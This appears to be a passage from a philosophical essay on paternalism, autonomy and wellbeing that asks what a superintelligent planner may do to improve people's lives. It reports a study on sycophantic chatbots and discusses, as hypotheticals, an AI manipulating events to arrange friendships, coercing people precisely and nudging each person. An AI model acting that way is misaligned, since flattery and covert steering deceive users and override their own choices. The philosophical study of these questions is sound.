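Two longer trials also found no lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups showed no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found no gain in social or emotional health from warmer chatbots over colder ones, though the warmer ones left people sadder when conversations ended and keener on AI companionship in future.

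### Does AI use crowd out friends?

A poor substitute for friendship does little harm if people keep their friends as well. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so lonely users may have turned to chatbots. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* and found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other. Heavier chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, though only on a single question. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more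 chatbot use, but the reverse relationship was not significant.

The best evidence that AI use displaces human contact comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the ban ended. The effects were small and self-reported, general emotional state did not change, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The result is interesting because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead, for example with a recipe.

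An assistant can also make friends seem worse by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with an AI that habitually agreed with them, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with real people. When offered a choice of AI styles, most people preferred the agreeable one because it made them feel most understood.

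### What a matchmaker may still do

A planner who wants people to have friends therefore can't succeed by threatening people into friendship or hiring actors to pose as friends, and it has some reason to be less helpful than it could be. If people become close partly by needing things from each other, an AI that provides a recipe whenever someone wants one removes a reason for that person to call their sister, and it might do better to suggest calling her.

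The planner can still decide who meets whom. In the Hungarian classrooms, seating students together at random produced about seven extra pairs of best friends for every hundred pairs of deskmates. A superintelligence that could predict who would like whom would do far better than random, and with good enough predictions it could determine who a person's friends and spouse will be without tampering with anyone's feelings. The two people would still do all the caring themselves, since nobody else can do it for them, but this would give them very little protection against the planner's choices.

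Who becomes friends already depends a lot on chance. Researchers have used alphabetical seating to study how friendships form, and nobody thinks a friendship between an Adams and an Allen is fake because they were seated by surname. If Nadia objects when she learns about the train, her complaint is that someone violated her autonomy by manipulating her, and she can make that complaint and still keep Tomas as a friend.

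## Does autonomy forbid interference or only raise its price?

Nadia can complain about the delayed train, but her friendship with Tomas may be worth far more to her than an undisturbed journey. If autonomy is one good among several, an agent that maximizes wellbeing will count her complaint against interfering, but will still interfere whenever the friendship is worth more. The friendship's value may not justify the interference if autonomy works differently from other goods, or if people have a right to run their own lives.

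### Adding up the goods

The simplest way to compare goods is to add them. Multiply the amount of each good in a life by how much a unit of it counts, and the total is the person's wellbeing:

wellbeing = (weight of autonomy × autonomy) + (weight of friendship × friendship) + …

On this additive model, interfering with someone benefits her when

weighted gain in other goods > weighted loss of autonomy.

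Nobody knows the true weights, but invented ones can illustrate the model. In this example, a person's autonomy gets a score from 0 to 100, all her other goods together get another score from 0 to 100, and each point of autonomy counts double.

Omar scores 70 for autonomy and 60 for everything else. Autonomy counts double, so his wellbeing is 60 + 2 × 70 = 200. He dislikes seat belts, and a new law makes him wear one. Suppose the belt lowers his chance of dying young by one percentage point, and that dying young would take away 50 points of other goods. The law then gives him an expected gain of half a point. He also loses one small choice, worth a tenth of a point of autonomy and so 0.2 points of wellbeing, which leaves him with an expected net gain of 0.3 points.

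Lena, a potter, has the same scores. A superintelligence could assign her to medical research, which would raise her other goods from 60 to 75. But the AI would then have decided what she does all day, so her autonomy would fall from 70 to 50. She would gain 15 points and lose 40, so the AI should leave her alone.

Now suppose that Lena's pottery is failing and she is lonely and often ill, so her other goods stand at 20. Raising them to 75 gains her 55 points for the same loss of 40, so the assignment leaves her 15 points better off. Under the additive model, then, the worse someone's life is going, the less protection she has against interference, however much she wants to run her life herself.

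Arneson weighs the loss of autonomy against the gains from interference. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* quotes him as writing that restricting someone's freedom for her own good will sometimes be wrong because "the loss in autonomy she would suffer would outweigh the gains". This holds only sometimes, because at other times the gains will be larger.

### Why choosing is worth something

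How much autonomy should count depends on why it is good. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), "Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being", Mill argued that people differ, so the same life won't suit them all. A man cannot get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he can choose from a whole warehouse, and Mill thought a life was harder to fit than boots. He also argued that judgement improves with use, and that someone who lets the world plan his life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. Elsewhere in the book he added that outsiders who interfere will probably do it wrongly.

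A superintelligence could get round much of this. It could work out which career would suit Lena, and it would seldom be wrong about her. She could exercise her judgement on other decisions. But Mill also conceded that a man might be guided along a good path without using any judgement, and asked what he would then be worth as a human being. He thought that exchanging people for automatons would be a considerable loss, even if the automatons built the houses, fought the battles and said the prayers. And he wrote that a reasonably sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". These passages suggest that running your own life is worth something even if somebody else could run it better.

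Thomas Hurka tried to explain why autonomy is valuable in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987). Someone who chooses pottery from ten possible careers makes it the case that she is a potter and also that she is not a lawyer, a nurse or a pilot. She has determined more about her life than someone who could only ever have been a potter and so decided none of this, even though both do the same work. On this account autonomy comes in degrees, so closing one career out of ten takes away a little of it and closing nine takes away nearly all. This fits the additive model and gives no reason to think that autonomy can never be outweighed.

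### Multiplication, thresholds and absolute priority

Some philosophers want autonomy to be more than one good added to the others, and one way to do this is to multiply. If Lena's autonomy is 0.7, her wellbeing is 0.7 times the value of her other goods. When her pottery is going well, the assigned career lowers her wellbeing from 60 × 0.7 = 42 to 75 × 0.5 = 37.5. When her pottery is failing, the same career raises her wellbeing from 14 to 37.5. These verdicts match those of the additive model, but multiplying implies that someone with no autonomy has no wellbeing, however healthy and well loved she is.

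That rules out total control, but it has strange consequences. It implies that warmth and milk add nothing to a newborn baby's wellbeing, because she has no autonomy. And if Lena is in such pain that her other goods stand at −20, cutting her autonomy from 0.7 to 0.5 raises her wellbeing from −14 to −10. On this model, taking freedom away from the people who suffer most would benefit them, even if it did nothing for their pain.

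A threshold avoids these results. Suppose that no gain in other goods can make up for pushing someone's autonomy below 40, and that above 40 the goods are added together. The AI could then require seat belts but could not make nearly all of anyone's decisions. Arneson has proposed a threshold of this kind for satisfaction, holding that a person's wellbeing is not satisfactory overall unless she has enough satisfaction. But a threshold creates a problem for people just above it. If Lena's autonomy is at 41, the AI may lower it by half a point for a modest benefit, but if it is at 40.2, the AI may not do so even to save her sight.

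A smoother version makes each point of autonomy count for more as fewer remain. It also guards against the gradual loss of autonomy. Three hundred laws as small as Omar's would take his autonomy from 70 to 40, though each lowers it by only a tenth of a point, and the later laws would need to bring much larger benefits than the first to be justified. This version seems the most plausible of the alternatives, but it gives up the idea of an absolute limit.

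The most demanding version gives autonomy absolute priority, so no gain in other goods can outweigh even a small loss of it. On this view, Omar may drive without his belt and Lena may keep her failing pottery. But it also implies that Lena should give up all her friends for slightly more control over her timetable, which hardly anyone believes.

| Version | Omar's seat belt | Assigned career when Lena is doing well | Assigned career when Lena is doing badly | Main difficulty |
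|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods add | benefits him | harms her | benefits her | little protection for people who are badly off |
| Autonomy multiplies the rest | benefits him | harms her | benefits her | babies have no wellbeing; less freedom helps people in misery |
| Threshold at 40 | benefits him | harms her | benefits her | tiny losses become decisive near the line |
| Absolute priority | harms him | harms her | harms her | friendship and health hardly matter |

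### Less freedom now for more later

Even giving autonomy absolute priority doesn't forbid interference, because interference can increase autonomy. Omar's sums didn't include the autonomy he would lose by dying. If he would lose 35 points of it by dying early, cutting the risk by one in a hundred saves an expected 0.35 points, while the law takes away only 0.1. An agent that cared only about a person's autonomy would therefore make Omar wear the belt. It would also operate on the man who refuses surgery that would give him twenty more years of running his own affairs.

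Selling oneself into slavery is the extreme case. Mill would not have the law enforce such a contract, because the man gives up all his later liberty in a single act. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, treats this as the point at which Mill lets a paternalistic reason into his liberal scheme. If what matters is how much autonomy a life contains, refusing to enforce the contract is easy to justify, because it denies the man one choice and preserves all his later ones.

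Believers in sovereignty have more trouble justifying interference for the sake of a person's future self. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), points out that the right Feinberg defends puts the present self in charge of the future one, and may even include giving that right up. He imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. If the choice is voluntary enough, a believer in sovereignty can't use later regret as a reason to stop them. An agent that counted every year of autonomy equally would give the older selves more weight, since they have most of the years.

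Such an agent might keep people in training for a very long time. If a year of supervision now adds more to later autonomy than it takes away, the agent should supervise, then repeat the calculation next year. Supervision will eventually stop being worthwhile, because fewer years remain to benefit from it, but that might not happen until the person is fifty. Mill accepted that the young need teaching and training, but he held that adults should interpret experience for themselves, even if more training would improve them.

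The agent might also restrict one person to protect the autonomy of others. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, supposes that B would be so shocked to see you interfere with A that B would not interfere with C in exactly the same way. If interference is just a bad outcome, it makes no difference whether you go ahead, because there will be one interference either way. If the sight also stopped somebody from interfering with D, then on this view you ought to go ahead. The same follows from any theory on which autonomy matters only as a total amount in the world, however much weight the theory gives it.

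### Arneson's case for hard paternalism

Arneson accepts that a life of being ordered about is not a good one, but he still thinks "a hard coercive shove away from the bad can improve anyone's life". His argument against an absolute right to be free from paternalism starts from how much paternalistic intrusions differ. A seat belt law barely affects people's interest in running their own lives, while a theocracy that dictates the proper response to nearly every important choice destroys it. When the intrusion is slight and the benefit enormous, Arneson thinks insisting on the right is fanaticism.

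Feinberg had already resisted this sort of comparison. He modelled personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of nations and argued that it is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat infringes a nation's sovereignty just as surely as a squadron of jets over the capital, though less seriously. A liberal who doesn't want to fight over seat belts should therefore leave them outside the protected territory and keep absolute protection for the decisions that shape a life, such as whom to marry and what work to do. The AI could then fasten Omar's belt but not choose Lena's career. This approach would also protect Lena when her life is going badly, which the additive model does not.

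Arneson's hardest case falls within that smaller range of cases. Tom, whom Arneson calls the Pouting Young Adult, has lost a job he wanted, or a partner, or a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. He is not deceived or mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it. But he wants above all to express his disappointment by killing himself. On Feinberg's view, others may not forcibly stop Tom if his choice is voluntary enough. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this has gone radically wrong.

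Feinberg partly answers this by requiring a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver and harder to reverse. Few people overwhelmed by a recent disappointment would meet his standard for ending their lives, and a bystander who couldn't tell whether Tom met it would be right to hold him back. Arneson stipulates that Tom does meet it. This is far-fetched, but a right that is supposed to have no exceptions must hold even in far-fetched cases, and a superintelligence might be able to tell whether someone meets the standard.

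Arneson's own explanation is that being alive is normally a precious opportunity, and that people have a duty, owed partly to others, not to waste it. An agent that maximized wellbeing would not need this duty to justify stopping Tom, because he has decades of friendship, work and self-direction ahead of him. Even counting only autonomy, he would be better off if stopped.

*Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) defends Feinberg by arguing that Arneson plays down certain drawbacks of hard paternalism. It grants that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, but holds that the drawbacks are large enough to make a powerful case against hard paternalism. This is a good reason to give autonomy more weight, but it doesn't show that the weight is infinite.

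### Who gains when nobody interferes?

Arneson also argues from fairness. People differ widely in how well they weigh options and carry out plans, and much of the difference comes from genes and upbringing. A law that removes a terrible option takes little from good choosers, who would never have chosen it, and protects bad choosers, who tend to be worse off already. If helping the worse off matters more, that is a further reason for the law. Arneson concludes that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers".

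Voigt, in *Paternalism and equality*, thinks this consideration is important but limited. Many egalitarians, including Arneson, regard an inequality as fair if it comes from choices for which people are responsible. On this view, if a gambler's ruin is his own doing, preventing it does not make society fairer. Arneson answers that bad judgement is largely bad luck. Voigt finds this better than the alternative answers, because a choice can be voluntary enough that overriding it is hard paternalism, yet depend so much on luck that it would be unfair to hold the chooser responsible.

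It is also difficult to tell who is choosing badly. A ban on very risky medical trials protects volunteers who misjudge the risk, but it also turns away people who understand the risk and want to help others. Voigt takes this objection from Sarah Edwards and James Wilson.

Voigt's deeper worry is about relational equality, which concerns whether people treat each other as equals rather than how much each has. She quotes Seana Shiffrin's complaint that a paternalist inserts her own will "merely because of its (perhaps only alleged) superiority". Lynn Jansen and Steven Wall, who defend restrictions on risky trials, reply that a general rule insults nobody in particular, since it implies only that some unnamed people choose badly. Voigt answers that people learn they are among those meant when the rule blocks what they would have chosen. She does not explain how to trade the two kinds of equality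 against each other, and Arneson's argument provides no way to do so either.

A superintelligence could tailor its interference to each person, so that good choosers and altruistic volunteers kept their options. But everyone is a bad chooser compared with a superintelligence, so an argument for protecting an unlucky minority becomes an argument for supervising everyone. Shiffrin's complaint would still apply, because the word "perhaps" leaves open that the person interfering may really know better.

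### Does Arneson need the endorsement he rejected?

Arneson wants to limit hard paternalism, partly for practical reasons such as the bluntness of laws, and partly because autonomy is on his list of goods. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that the appeal to autonomy implicitly brings back the endorsement constraint, which he had rejected. On his account, an autonomous person pursues goals she has adopted after reflection, so her attitudes are part of what makes her autonomous. If autonomy is important enough to restrain the state, then her considered rejection of a policy also restrains it, and endorsement seems to matter after all.

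This charge is weaker than it looks. Suppose that Lena, after much thought, sees no value in learning Latin, and somebody forces her to learn it. Under a strict endorsement constraint, her rejection means that knowing Latin does her no good at all. On Arneson's view, knowing Latin does her some good, being forced reduces her autonomy, and whether she is better off overall depends on which effect is larger. His view also doesn't require autonomous people to value autonomy. Ben Colburn argues in *Forbidden ways of life* (2008) that people can live autonomously without valuing it. To live autonomously, Lena does have to care about something, such as pottery, but Arneson never denied that attitudes can be part of a good.

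The study also asks how Arneson can justify stopping Tom but not a dying patient in incurable pain. It argues that life is on the list in both cases, so the list alone cannot distinguish them, and someone has to judge what life still offers from the standpoint of a reasonable person in that situation. But a list theorist can count how much of each good remains. Tom has decades of most of them ahead, while the patient in Arneson's example has months of pain and some crossword puzzles. The study is right, though, that Arneson's limits are all matters of degree, so nothing in his theory marks a point at which interference must stop.

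Conditional objectivism is a compromise meant to limit benevolent interference. It holds that a good doesn't benefit a person who would reject it after sincere, informed reflection. Her reflection must also be free from adaptive preferences, which are desires formed by adjusting to bad circumstances, but her reasons don't have to be correct.

As Arneson describes him, Tom doesn't deny that his future would be good for him, but he doesn't want it now. He has therefore not rejected it in the relevant sense, and the theory allows people to stop him. But suppose Tom has read widely, thought clearly and concluded that nothing in human life is worth having. Nihilism is a borderline case, as the study acknowledges. If Tom's reasoning meets the theory's standard, the goods in his future would not benefit him, so they can't justify stopping him. If it fails because nihilism is false, the standard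 depends on whether his conclusion is correct, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

Rawls's grass-counting mathematician meets the conditions more easily, since she is fully informed and has no neurosis. If she judges that mathematics has no value for her, conditional objectivism implies that it has no value for her. People who turned to objective lists because of her case therefore still face the problem they wanted to avoid.

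The condition also applies to autonomy. Suppose Agnes enters a convent after years of reflection, convinced that deciding things for herself is worth nothing. Autonomy is then not a good for her, so if an agent forces her to move to a healthier convent, the loss of autonomy does not reduce her wellbeing. On Arneson's simpler view, it still does. So a condition designed to limit interference can sometimes make interference easier to justify.

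### Interference as a wrong

The objections so far treat autonomy as something people can have more or less of. Feinberg considers four ways a person's right to run her own life might relate to her good. The right might exist only because using it is usually good for her. Using it might always be best for her. The right might need to be balanced against her good when the two conflict. Or the right might be basic, so that it holds even when she uses it to harm herself. Feinberg prefers this last view, on which autonomy is "even more important a thing than personal well-being".

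Feinberg objects that Mill showed only that overriding someone's choice always involves some loss to her, and could not show that this loss is always greater than the harm prevented. *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (2013) likewise finds dubious assumptions about wellbeing behind the claim that running one's own life always turns out best. If that claim were true, a wellbeing-maximizer would never have reason to interfere. Without it, the basic right is the only one of the four that could forbid interference altogether.

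Darwall's example shows why someone might believe in such a right. When a girl is small, her parents may make her eat her vegetables, thinking of little but her welfare. In middle age she comes back to live with them. Suppose they consider everything, including how much making her own decisions contributes to her wellbeing, and conclude that she will be better off if they press her to eat her broccoli. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but his main objection is that, even if they are right, they have had "one or two thoughts too many" and ignored her authority to demand that they leave the matter to her.

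David Enoch's *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) starts from the assumption that a life shaped largely by a person's own values and choices is to that extent better. Enoch distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Non-alienation is living in a way that fits your own deepest values, and sovereignty is having the final say. An AI that understood Lena perfectly could arrange a life that fitted her values without ever asking her, which would give her non-alienation without sovereignty.

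In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch uses the distinction to argue that hypothetical consent (what someone would agree to if asked) matters morally. If Lena is unconscious, the fact that she would have agreed to an operation is a good reason to go ahead, because the operation fits her values. If she is awake and says no, telling her that a better-informed Lena would have said yes does not protect her sovereignty. Conditional objectivism relies on what people would say after ideal reflection, so it protects them from having alien values imposed on them but not from being overruled.

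Feinberg's appeal to sovereignty also has a weakness. As a soft paternalist, he allows interference when a serious mistake of fact makes a choice involuntary, as when someone sprinkles poison on her food thinking it is salt. Compared with a superintelligence, most people are wrong about something that matters to any large decision, so this exception alone could let the AI interfere almost anywhere. But in Mill's example, a bystander may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. An AI that can explain the facts in a few seconds rarely has that justification, so it should usually tell people what they have missed and then let them decide.

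Arneson argues that Feinberg's requirement of voluntariness looks like a retreat from his own ideal of personal sovereignty. A nation has the right to base its policies on delusions, so if people are sovereign as nations are, they should have the right to act on their own delusions.

### Can a theory of wellbeing adopt sovereignty?

The easiest way to bring sovereignty into a theory of wellbeing is to add respect to the list of things that are good for a person, so that being overruled is itself bad for her. This handles the broccoli case well, since the insult surely harms the daughter more than the vitamins benefit her. But everything on the list has a weight, so a big enough benefit would outweigh the insult. The theory would also recommend insulting A to prevent similar insults to C and D. The daughter, however, demands that her parents not overrule her, and they don't meet that demand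 by overruling her in a way that makes two other families behave better.

A list theorist can still believe in sovereignty if she treats it as a principle about what others may do, not as another part of wellbeing. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law* (2003), discusses Herman Melville's Bartleby, a clerk who "would prefer not to" do his work and ends up in prison, where he prefers not to eat and starves. She argues that he got what he preferred and was worse off for it. Someone who cares about more than how well lives go could agree and still deny that the jailers had any right to force-feed him. An agent that aims solely to maximize wellbeing can accept that denial only as a rule of thumb, to be dropped when breaking it would do more good.

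Believing in objective goods also makes an absolute right to sovereignty harder to accept. Feinberg held that a person's good depends mainly on what she basically wants, and Arneson remarks that this makes Feinberg's absolute right easier to accept. If only satisfied desires are at stake, perhaps it doesn't matter much when someone throws some of them away. But respecting a refusal can mean letting someone lose a great deal if friendship and achievement are good for people whatever they want.

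Arneson's distinction between strong and weak rights offers a middle position. A weak right has weight beyond the person's wellbeing, but can be overridden when enough is at stake. It might protect Lena when her pottery is failing, since the assigned career would leave her only 15 points better off, but it would not protect Tom.

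## Can good lives be promoted without coercion?

Arneson and Feinberg disagree about when anyone may force people to do what is good for them. A planner with enough money might seldom need to use force. The planner could pay half the rent on Lena's pottery studio, tax cigarettes, or put salads where people will see them first. If such methods work, autonomy could be a reason to avoid force without being a reason to leave people's lives alone.

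Joseph Raz built the best-known theory of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As a political perfectionist, he wants the state to promote good ways of living, but he thinks it may coerce people only to prevent harm. According to a British Academy memoir, he eventually distanced himself from the label "perfectionism", though others still apply it to him.

### From autonomy to a limit on coercion

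Raz calls an autonomous person "part author of his own life". Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz distinguishes living such a life from merely being able to. Someone who has every opportunity but drifts from one thing to the next is able to live autonomously but doesn't, and the ability matters only because people can use it.

This ability depends on an adequate range of options, independence from coercion and manipulation, and mental abilities such as planning.

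Raz uses two examples to explain what makes a range of options adequate. A man has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing more important. A woman is alone on a small island with an animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions are important, but they are all about staying alive. Neither leads an autonomous life, although nobody is coercing them. An adequate range has to include large choices, such as careers and friends, as well as small ones. It must be varied enough for people to use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about and imagining things. It must also give people more than one way to continue the lives they have. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless she obeys him, her options are inadequate, even if she could be happy in another job.

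Many options exist only because of other people. For example, nobody can be an architect in a society that has no such profession. Leaving people alone therefore doesn't guarantee them autonomy, and Raz concludes that governments have a duty to help create the conditions for it.

His most disputed claim is that autonomy has value only when people use it in pursuit of the good. A man may autonomously choose to be cruel to animals, but choosing it autonomously doesn't make his life any better. So the state has no reason to provide bad options, and removing those options takes nothing valuable from people.

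This seems to lead to a state that bans every worthless pastime. Raz avoids that result with a claim about how coercion works. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, sets out the argument as Jonathan Quong reconstructs it:

1. We should not reduce people's ability to choose the good autonomously in order to stop them choosing badly.
2. In practice, the state cannot coerce people away from bad options without also interfering with their pursuit of good ones.
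3. So the state should not coerce people just to stop them choosing badly.

Prison is the clearest case of coercion blocking good choices along with bad ones. A man imprisoned for gambling cannot go to the casino, but he also cannot go to work or attend his daughter's wedding. In the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), Raz therefore recommends a non-coercive perfectionism that maintains the conditions in which people can choose among many good lives.

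The result is a version of Mill's harm principle with two differences. Raz counts lacking the conditions of autonomy as a harm, so the state may tax people to help provide them. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), he allows coercion to prevent harm to anyone, including the person coerced. If a welder who refuses to wear goggles goes blind, he will lose many of the options he could have made a life from, so the state may require the goggles. But it may not forbid him to watch game shows every evening, because he can stop whenever he likes. Colburn reads Raz as ruling out all coercion that is only for the person's own sake, but this seems too strong, since Burra also finds room in the theory for paternalism that serves autonomy. According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009), Raz does rule out making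 victimless immorality a crime, though the law may discourage it.

### What if coercion were precise?

Quong objects that the second premise depends on what states happen to be able to do. Precisely targeted coercion could keep people from a bad option and leave all their good ones untouched. If a casino's doors locked whenever one particular compulsive gambler approached, and nothing else in his life changed, Raz's argument would give no reason to object. Governments can rarely be so precise, but a superintelligence might be every time, so the argument limits it much less than it limits a government.

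Raz thinks coercion can insult people by treating them as unable to run their own lives, and he could appeal to this in reply. But he also says that coercion by an ideal liberal state, guided by a commitment to protecting autonomy, would not be insulting. The same would seem to apply to coercion by a superintelligence with that commitment.

Quong poses a dilemma for Raz. The supposed wrong in precise coercion, such as domination or distrust, is either absent when the forbidden option is clearly bad or also present when the state uses subsidies and incentives. Raz must therefore accept more coercion or give up some of the gentler methods.

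Colburn tries to avoid this problem by making responsibility part of autonomy. If a woman's life matches her values by luck, or through "benevolent external management", she hasn't made it herself. To be autonomous, she must bring that life about through her own free actions, in a way that makes it appropriate to praise or blame her for it. Coercion reduces her responsibility for what she does, so it always reduces her autonomy, however bad the forbidden option was.

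This is a good answer to the idea that precise coercion does no harm. But Colburn also assumes that a commitment to autonomy forbids reducing anyone's autonomy except for the sake of other people. An agent that counts autonomy as one part of wellbeing has no reason to accept that assumption, since stopping the gambler tonight may leave him more autonomous later.

### Subsidies, taxes and lessons

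If a planner pays half the rent on pottery studios, Lena can still become a lawyer, and nobody has threatened her. Jeremy Waldron thinks she may still have a complaint. The subsidy makes pottery cheaper without changing its merits, and he argues that deliberately changing the payoffs of someone's choice can be manipulation. He also finds it insulting, because it treats her as "incapable of making independent moral decisions".

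According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Sher replies that no government can avoid influencing what people want or what their choices cost. A new railway makes some jobs easier to reach than others, whether or not anyone planned this. If such influences leave people autonomous when they are accidental, Sher argues, they don't reduce autonomy just because a government produces them on purpose.

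That reply addresses the effects of a subsidy better than it addresses the insult. If Lena's rent fell because of a recession, she would have nobody to resent. A planner who lowers it to keep her in pottery has formed a view about what she should do with her life. Ronald Dworkin wanted the influences on people's choices to come from millions of separate decisions, not from a majority imposing its own. Quong argues that perfectionist policies deny people's equal status by presuming that some of them can't work out for themselves how to live. Perfectionists answer that presuming someone can make mistakes is no insult, and that states presume it whenever they enforce a disputed view of justice. This answer is more convincing when citizens can also correct the officials, and they might be unable to correct a superintelligence.

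Taxes raise a further problem because the state collects them by force. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* describes using tax money to support good ways of life as only indirect coercion, which citizens' welfare can justify. Raz can add that taxpayers already have a duty to help provide one another with good options. A tax meant to discourage a bad activity is harder to defend in this way. Gamblers can pay a small tax on betting and carry on, but a tax of a thousand pounds a bet is effectively a ban.

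Education fits Raz's theory best because it develops the mental abilities that autonomy requires. Unlike making an activity cheaper, teaching people why it is valuable gives them reasons they can examine and reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view of respect on which a state respects its citizens' ability to reason when it supports a sound ideal and explains why. This defence would fail if the state used lessons to frighten people or to hide opposing arguments.

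A state can sometimes close a worthless option without threatening anyone. For example, it can stop selling tickets for a lottery it runs, but to close private lotteries it has to threaten the companies with penalties. The distinction matters less for a superintelligence that runs most of the economy, because it could remove almost any option by no longer supplying it.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, in a way that psychologists know affects behaviour, without removing any option or making it noticeably harder or more expensive to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) made the idea famous. A standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they tick a box to leave. How well nudges work is controversial, but suppose they work.

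In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) tries to explain why even harmless-looking nudges seem to go against autonomy. He imagines that he keeps kosher but is weak-willed around bacon. The owner of his cafeteria moves the bacon away from eye level, and he eats something else. He keeps his sovereignty, since he could have taken the bacon just as easily, and his non-alienation, since his lunch fits his deepest commitments. But it fits them because the owner moved the bacon, not because Enoch decided that it should. He compares himself to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke, and so lacks the full achievement of hitting it because of his skill.

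The owner has to put the bacon somewhere, and Enoch accepts Sunstein's point that no arrangement is neutral and that every choice has many causes. He therefore asks what explains a choice. If a good explanation of why the customer left the bacon has to mention the owner's plan, the customer's autonomy was incomplete. Enoch doesn't conclude that the owner acted wrongly, which is a separate question.

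Nudging seems a greater offence against autonomy when the nudger can better predict how people will respond. A cafeteria owner knows that moving the salads will sell more of them, but not which customers will buy one. A superintelligence that could arrange the counter differently for each customer might determine what everyone eats, even though they could all still take something else.

| Method | What it changes | When it fails to respect independence |
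|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | the price of a good option | if it treats people as unable to judge for themselves |
| Tax on a bad activity | the price of a bad option | if hardly anyone could afford to pay |
| Education | people's abilities and the reasons they know | if it works by fear or one-sided information |
| Withdrawing a worthless option | what people can choose | if it takes threats to stop others supplying it |
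| Nudge | how the options appear | if the nudge explains the choice better than the person's own decision does |

### Which options are worth having?

All these methods change the options open to a person. In the lecture *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall gives two reasons why a planner who cares about autonomy should not always add more options. First, people run their lives partly by making binding commitments. A couple who marry give up other possible futures, and a planner who kept reopening those futures would undo their choice. Second, some options entice people away from plans they care about. A reformed gambler may have more control over his life in a town without a casino.

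Wall therefore looks at the quality of an option set as well as its size. Quality depends partly on whether the options are worthwhile and partly on whether they engage the person who has them. For example, adding excellent music schools will not help someone who is interested only in boats.

This partly agrees with Raz, but it doesn't follow that bad options never matter. Enoch concludes in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) that Raz makes the link between autonomy and the good too strong. Two of Wall's examples also suggest this. In the first, a man could spend his days splitting pebbles on a beach. That would be worthless, but deliberately rejecting it for something better may make him slightly more autonomous. The second comes from a story Bernard Williams tells, in which the painter Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. He wrongs his family, but he is pursuing something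 good, and leaving may be the only way to lead the life he has been working towards.

If these verdicts are right, a planner who removes bad options sometimes takes something of value from people, though perhaps not much. Wall agrees that one more worthless option generally adds nothing for someone who already has plenty of good ones. Gauguin has an interest in being able to leave, but he has no claim on anyone to make it possible.

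The more serious problem for Raz is how to tell when someone has enough good options. Wall notes that the Old Order Amish can move about, use their imaginations and care for each other, so their community seems to satisfy Raz's test of variety, though Wall thinks it plainly offers too little choice. The test also doesn't account for what a particular person needs. Suppose a man has built his life around his family's farm, and competition then drives such farms out of business. He could still retrain as an electrician or move to the city, so he has many options by any general standard, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall calls the options a person needs to lead his chosen life his vital options. Raz himself says that the longer people have been committed to a project, the less able they are to replace it.

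The farmer has a claim to his farm only if his interest in it is strong enough to justify what others would have to give up. Wall thinks the claim is stronger the harder it would be for the farmer to start again, and that it can also grow with the number of people who want the same way of life to survive. Society may still decide that cheap food matters more, but Wall says it should then admit that it is putting its economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy, and not console itself that he has enough options. A planner couldn't avoid such decisions by giving everyone more options, because preserving old ways of life can hinder new ones.

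### Does it matter who closes the option?

A farmer whose farm is closed by a ministry may have the same alternatives as if it had closed without anyone intending it. According to Burra, Raz thinks that deliberate interference always invades a person's autonomy, while an identical loss from natural causes doesn't necessarily do so.

Wall doubts that losing an option to interference is much worse than losing it to circumstance. You lose the same trip whether a pandemic or a government stops you from travelling. He accepts that unjustified interference can do some extra damage by making the remaining options less valuable. This extra damage, which he calls the differential, depends on who interferes. It can be large if your spouse or employer does, because the interference spoils a relationship that much of your life depends on. It is very small for a stranger you meet once. Wall thinks it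 is also tiny for a modern state, because most people's dealings with their government are impersonal.

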